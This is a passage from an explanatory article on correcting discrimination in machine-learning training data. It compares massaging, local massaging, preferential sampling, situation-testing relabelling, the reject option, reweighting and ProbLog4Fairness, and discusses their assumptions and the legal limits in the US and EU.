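On the US data, ordinary massaging brought the parity difference to zero but pushed the unexplained difference past zero, putting men at a disadvantage. It overshot most when the explanatory attribute was closely related to both sex and income, such as marital status, and less when it was age or working hours. On the Dutch data, it overshot when education was the explanatory attribute.

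Local massaging reduced the unexplained difference to nearly zero on the US data for every attribute except "relationship". It did less well on the Dutch data. Žliobaitė and colleagues say this is because they designed the method for data in which other attributes are strong proxies for sex, and the Dutch data have few of those. Accuracy against the historical labels fell by at most 5%.

Sometimes several attributes, such as working hours and experience, together explain a difference. If every combination of values is a separate category, people soon have nobody to be compared with, and the measure finds no discrimination. Žliobaitė and colleagues instead grouped similar people with a clustering algorithm, leaving out sex, income and the attributes most closely tied to sex. With 5 to 16 groups, local massaging removed the unexplained difference, while ordinary massaging overcorrected. The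 researchers present this as an illustration and leave the best way of forming groups to later work.

### When the wrong attribute does the explaining

If the explanatory attribute is poorly chosen, local massaging can change fair labels or leave unfair ones unchanged. *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Data Release* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2016) gives an invented example of each, in which applicants to two engineering subjects have either a low or a high test score.

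In one example, each subject admits men and women with the same test score at the same rate, but more women choose the more selective subject. When applicants are compared by test score alone, women's admission rate is 10 percentage points lower than men's among both low and high scorers. Local massaging that uses test score as its explanatory attribute would therefore change labels even though every subject's decisions were fair, just as ordinary massaging does.

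In the other example, men and women have equal admission rates within each subject, so local massaging by subject would change nothing. But women's admission rate is 5 or 6 points lower than men's among low scorers and 10 points higher among high scorers, and the two gaps cancel out.

Zhang and colleagues propose choosing the attributes from a causal graph, a diagram of which attributes directly influence which others. If the graph is right, it is enough to compare men and women who are alike on everything else that directly influences the decision. In both examples, that means comparing men and women with the same subject and the same test score.

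Zhang and colleagues also tested local massaging on the two census datasets, applying it for one attribute after another, and then looked for gaps of at least 5 points in small subgroups defined by several attributes at once. In the US data, the number of subgroups with such a gap fell from 139 to 97 out of 376, and in the Dutch data from 12 to 4 out of 12. Correcting the labels for one attribute can upset the balance for another. Some of the remaining gaps in the US data are probably due to chance, which they concede can produce large gaps in small subgroups.

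### Who decides what may explain a difference

No formula can determine which attributes are acceptable explanations. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave the choice to the law or to experts in the field. Kamiran and Žliobaitė do the same in *Explainable and Non-explainable Discrimination in Classification* (2013), where the example is men being recruited more often because more of them have higher education. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026), which is mainly about the demographics of AI-generated content, makes the same point about comparing groups within categories, and warns that the attributes used can encode past unfairness.

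The case for allowing explanations is that decision-makers should answer for their own decisions. If engineering and medicine both treat men and women alike, it is hard to identify a rejected woman whom either course wronged, and a man who loses his positive label is penalised for a choice that other people made. Some laws require this kind of comparison. The US Equal Pay Act of 1963, which Kamiran and Calders cite, requires equal pay for men and women in the same workplace whose jobs are substantially equal.

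The objection is that the explanatory attribute may itself result from discrimination. Suppose that 50 of the 100 women wanted to study engineering, but the university's advisers talked 30 of them into applying for medicine. Without that advice, fair admissions would have given women 35 places instead of 26. The advice therefore caused half of the 18-point difference, yet the formula counts all of it as explained. The same problem arises with working hours if an employer offers women fewer hours.

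Discrimination can also remain hidden when men and women are admitted at equal rates within a category, for example if only exceptionally well-prepared women apply to engineering. Suppose that 14 of the 20 women deserved a place and the course admitted 10, the same 50% as for men. Local massaging would not correct the four unfair rejections. The statistician William Kruskal raised a related objection to Bickel's analysis of Berkeley. He showed that comparisons within departments can mislead if some unrecorded factor, such as the applicant's state of residence, affects both the choice of department and the decision.

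Bhadane and colleagues re-examined the figures for Berkeley's six largest departments and concluded that whether the admissions were fair is "undecidable" from the data. They tested whether hidden factors of this kind could account for the figures without any direct influence of sex on the decisions. The data passed easily, but given how applicants were spread over the six departments, they would have passed even if every department had admitted all the men and rejected all the women. We can therefore learn little about Berkeley's conduct from the result. It does show that comparing admission rates within departments cannot settle whether admissions were fair without assuming something about how well qualified the applicants were.

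A reasonable way to decide whether an attribute justifies part of a difference is to ask who influenced it. An organisation shouldn't use job grades to explain a pay gap if its own managers assigned the grades, unless it has checked those decisions too. It has a better case for using a qualification that people earned before they applied, if the job requires it. Even then, unequal access to education may be a reason to help the group that is behind. But relabelling old decisions is a poor way to do that, because it records those decisions as wrong when the unfairness happened earlier.

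Whoever chooses the explanatory attribute should do so before seeing the results. In the US census data, race explains almost none of the income gap between men and women, while the "relationship" attribute explains a large part of it, mainly because the values "husband" and "wife" reveal a person's sex. An organisation that tried every attribute and kept the one that left the smallest unexplained difference would probably end up with a proxy for sex.

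## Other methods and when to prefer them

Local massaging still changes labels. Most of the alternatives either keep the original labels or choose which ones to change by a different rule, and each makes its own assumption about what went wrong in the data.

### Preferential sampling

Kamiran and Calders proposed preferential sampling in their 2012 paper as a way to reach parity without changing any labels. It uses a ranker, as massaging does, and makes four adjustments to the training data:

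- In the deprived group, it copies the lowest-scoring people with a positive label and removes the highest-scoring people with a negative one.
- In the favoured group, it removes the lowest-scoring people with a positive label and copies the highest-scoring people with a negative one.

The illustration has 20 people in each group, with 8 positive labels in the deprived group and 12 in the favoured one. Parity requires 10 in each, so each adjustment involves two people. Massaging would swap the labels of two pairs. The adjustments in the two methods are always the same size, apart from rounding, because both methods bring each group to the overall share of positive labels. The other method removes from the data the two rejected women to whom massaging would have given positive labels.

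In the census data, each adjustment would involve about 2,106 people, but only about 1,770 women have a positive label, so each of these women would appear at least twice and about 340 would appear three times. No record would be false, but a learner that memorises its data could rely too heavily on a few unusual women. With a decision tree, the method reduced the parity difference on these data from 16.5 points to 3.3, while accuracy fell from about 86% to 84%.

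Kamiran and Calders assume that people near the decision boundary are the most likely to have suffered or benefited from discrimination. This assumption is about biased decisions, so preferential sampling can still go wrong when the labels are true but the sample is biased. In the earlier example where half of the positive women were missing, it would raise the scores of both strong and weak women and lower those of both strong and weak men. Women would end up 16 points ahead in the population, compared with 8 after massaging. Copying and removing people at random within each combination of group and label avoids this, because it approximates reweighing.

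### Relabelling by comparison with similar people

In a legal situation test, two applicants who differ only in, for example, ethnicity apply for the same job. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011) imitate this test with past records in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention*. For a woman with a negative label, the program finds the women and the men most similar to her. If the outcomes of these two groups differ significantly, it treats her as a victim of discrimination and changes her label before training. According to Kamiran and Calders, the relabelling continues until all labels are consistent, whereas massaging stops at parity.

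The invented data on degrees from Favier and colleagues illustrate the difference. Suppose people with the same degree count as similar, and a gap of 20 points is enough to act on. Only women with a master's or doctorate are that far behind men with the same degree. Relabelling every rejected woman at those two levels changes seven labels, and no man's label changes. If men and women with the same degree are equally deserving, five of the seven changes are right, and the number of wrong labels falls from 5 to 2, whereas massaging raised it to 17.

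The women's share of positive labels is still about 25 points below the men's. Kamiran and Calders think data cleaned this way are probably preferable legally, but doubt whether a classifier trained on such data would be free of discrimination by their measure. The remaining gap is acceptable only if the degree is a fair reason for it.

The comparison also assumes that the records contain everything relevant and that discrimination did not shape the recorded attributes. Alvarez and Ruggieri use a causal model to address the second assumption in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*. They ask what the outcome would have been if the person had belonged to the other group, taking into account that this could also have changed attributes such as working hours.

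### The reject option

The reject option classifier makes the same kind of swap as massaging, but on the predictions of a finished model. Within a band of uncertain scores around the cut-off, it accepts everyone from the deprived group and rejects everyone from the favoured group. With a band from 40% to 60%, this is the same as using a cut-off of 40% for women and 60% for men.

The engineer sets the width of the band on validation data, aiming for parity or another criterion, such as equal true positive rates. Legast and colleagues, however, expected the versions that compare predictions with biased labels to preserve some of the bias. The method needs no retraining, and the engineer can adjust the band later if the gap changes.

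Like massaging, the parity version assumes that the two groups deserve equal shares of positive decisions and that the uncertain cases are the right ones to change. It can do less harm than massaging if the sample is biased, because a model trained on a biased sample may still predict well and leave few decisions to reverse. Legast and colleagues use this to explain why it did less harm after self-selection. After malicious selection, it did more harm than massaging because every excessive correction directly changed a decision.

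### Weights inferred from an assumed bias

In Jiang and Nachum's model of label bias, which assumes a fair world with parity, the odds of a positive label are wrong by the same factor for everyone in a group. Their algorithm finds the correction by trial:

1. Train a classifier with equal weights for all examples.
2. Compare each group's share of positive predictions with the overall share.
3. In groups below the overall share, raise the weight of positive examples relative to negative ones. In groups above it, do the opposite.
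4. Retrain with the new weights, and repeat.

If the bias halved women's odds, the correct weights are 2/3 for women with a positive label and 1/3 for women with a negative one. For example, a recorded probability of 33% means one positive case for every two negative ones, so doubling the relative weight of positive cases restores the fair probability of 50%.

Reweighing calculates its weights once, from the labels. Jiang and Nachum's method keeps adjusting the weights until the predictions are close to parity, which helps because the gap between groups often returns during training. It works less well when the classifier cannot use group membership. On the census data, when the classifier had access to the sensitive attributes, their measure of deviation from parity fell from 0.117 to 0.004 and the error rate rose from about 14% to 16.5%. Without access, the deviation fell from 0.111 to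 0.033 and the error rate rose from about 14% to 17.4%.

They also changed a random fifth of the labels in a set of handwritten digits to "2". A model trained on these labels without weighting classified 88.2% of test digits correctly. Weighting raised this to 96.2%, close to the 97.9% of a model trained on the true labels. This is a favourable test, because digits are much easier to predict than hiring decisions and they supplied the correct share of twos.

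Weights have another advantage over relabelling. Selection bias can distort the odds in the same way as the kind of label bias Jiang and Nachum describe, so an engineer who suspects one or the other can use weights without deciding which it is.

### Writing the bias into the model

With ProbLog4Fairness, the user describes the suspected bias as logical rules with probabilities. In an example from Adriaensen and colleagues, applicants who can repay a loan get one, except for 10% of those from poor neighbourhoods, who are refused because of bias.

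During training, a neural network estimates each person's fair label, and the rules convert that estimate into a prediction of the recorded label. Suppose that women lose 30% of the positive labels they deserve. If the network gives a woman a 60% chance of deserving a positive label, the rules give her a 42% chance of having one on record (0.7 × 60%). Training compares this prediction with her recorded label, so the network can fit biased records while its estimates stay fair. Afterwards, the user discards the rules and makes decisions with the network alone.

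This method doesn't have to assume that the groups would be at parity in a fair world. When Adriaensen and colleagues simulated groups that really differed, it removed the effect of the bias and kept the real difference, while massaging and the other corrective methods wrongly pushed the difference to zero.

This method requires someone to supply the error rates, either from background knowledge or from a sample with both biased and fair labels. The program can't reliably learn the rates together with the classifier, because different combinations of the two fit the records equally well. Moderate mistakes seem tolerable, since small errors in the assumed rate did little harm when the true rate was 30%.

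The rules have to stay in use if the attributes used for decisions are biased too. For example, the number of days worked in the past three years understates the job stability of women who took maternity leave. Correcting that figure for a new applicant requires knowing her sex.

### What the methods require, and what the law allows

| Method | Group membership needed for each decision? | Training records altered? | What a person can learn about their treatment |
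|---|---|---|---|
| Massaging | No | Yes, labels | Which attributes counted, but not which changed labels affected the result |
| Preferential sampling | No | Copied or removed, labels kept | Which attributes counted, but not which copies or removals affected the result |
| Nearest-neighbour relabelling | No | Yes, labels | Which attributes counted, and for past cases, how similar people fared |
| Reject option | Yes | No | That their score was in the band and their group decided the outcome |
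| Jiang and Nachum's weights | No, but the gap may be larger without it | No | Which attributes counted, and the weights for each group |
| ProbLog4Fairness | Only for some biases | No | Which bias the user assumed, and at what rate |

The reject option's decisions are the easiest to explain clearly, but explaining one means admitting that someone from the other group with the same score would have received the opposite decision. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, as amended in 1991, forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Applying a reject option to such a test would very probably break this rule. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Kamiran and Calders cite, prohibits discrimination in every aspect of a credit transaction.

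The legal position of relabelled training data is less clear. Jiang and Nachum warn that changing labels may be illegal because a court could regard it as training on falsified data, and they present their method of weighting examples as closer to legal standards. This is an argument by computer scientists, who cite Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, and not a court ruling. Like relabelling, weighting can also use race or sex.

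The European Union's Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums, despite the higher accident rates of male drivers. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to look for biases in their data that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but Ceccon and colleagues complain that it doesn't define how. The Act also lets these providers process specially protected data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This permission doesn't by itself justify treating people differently. The rules in both places can change, so an organisation should take legal advice on the current text before using any of these methods.

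### Several groups or attributes

Kamiran and Calders warn that two sensitive attributes can interact. For example, Black women may be at a disadvantage while white women are favoured, even though women as a whole are behind. Suppose there are 100 people in each of four groups, and massaging gives men and women the same rate of positive labels. The table shows the number in each group with a positive label, assuming that demotions affect Black and white men equally.

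| | White men | Black men | White women | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 50 | 50 | 60 | 20 |
| After massaging by sex | 45 | 45 | 70 | 20 |
| After equalising all four groups | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Ten women gain a positive label, and a ranker trained on these records will probably rank ten white women highest. Men and women would then have positive labels at equal rates, but the gap between white and Black women would grow from 40 points to 50.

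One can extend the swap by treating every combination of attributes as a separate group. The number of labels to change in each group is its size multiplied by the difference between its share of positive labels and the overall share. Here, 25 Black women gain a positive label, while 15 white women and 10 men lose one. This changes 50 labels instead of 20. With more attributes, the groups soon become too small for a ranker to learn much about them.

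Jiang and Nachum's method allows overlapping groups. It applies one correction for women and another for Black people to a Black woman's odds, but this doesn't guarantee parity for Black women unless the engineer adds them as a separate group. Their test on the COMPAS data used two racial groups and two sexes, but not the combinations.

Adriaensen and colleagues corrected labels for whether the person in a celebrity photograph had a slightly open mouth. The errors were related to smiling, blurriness and high cheekbones, and correcting for all three together worked much better than correcting for only one. *A Principled Approach for Data Bias Mitigation* (2025) handles several sensitive attributes and more than two outcomes by adding real records from other datasets. This avoids false labels but depends on finding suitable records.

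Massaging is even harder to apply to a numerical sensitive attribute, such as parents' income, because it requires groups. One would have to divide the incomes into bands, and the result would depend on the cutoffs. Kamiran and Calders left this problem to future work.

### Software

AIF360, an open-source library first developed at IBM, contains many common fairness methods. Legast and colleagues used it for every correction method in their comparison except massaging, which they programmed themselves. Their code is public, and scikit-fair and Empulse also offer versions of massaging.

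Methods with the same name may use different algorithms. *FairSelect* (2026) presents software that includes local massaging, but describes it as changing labels near the decision boundary within demographic groups to equalise the groups' positive rates, and doesn't mention an explanatory attribute.

The ten job applicants are a convenient test for an implementation of ordinary massaging. With the published scores, it should change exactly two labels, those of the woman with a score of 40% and the man with a score of 69%.

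### Matching the method to the suspected bias

If nobody knows which bias is present, practitioners should audit the labels and compare the data with the population before correcting anything. The last column of the table gives the most important condition to check before relying on each method.

| Suspected problem | Method to try first | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Undeserving people took limited places from deserving ones | Massaging | The ranker's order reflects merit |
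| One group lost positive labels at a known rate | ProbLog4Fairness | The error rates come from reliable evidence |
| Similar people received different decisions | Nearest-neighbour relabelling | The attributes are relevant and unbiased |
| The labeller was biased but tried to be accurate | Jiang and Nachum's weights | The fair world has parity |
| People are missing because of their group and outcome | Reweighing | The fair world has parity |
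| Another attribute justifies part of the gap | Local massaging | That attribute is not itself a result of discrimination |
| The labels are biased, but retraining is impossible | Reject option | The law allows decisions based on group membership |
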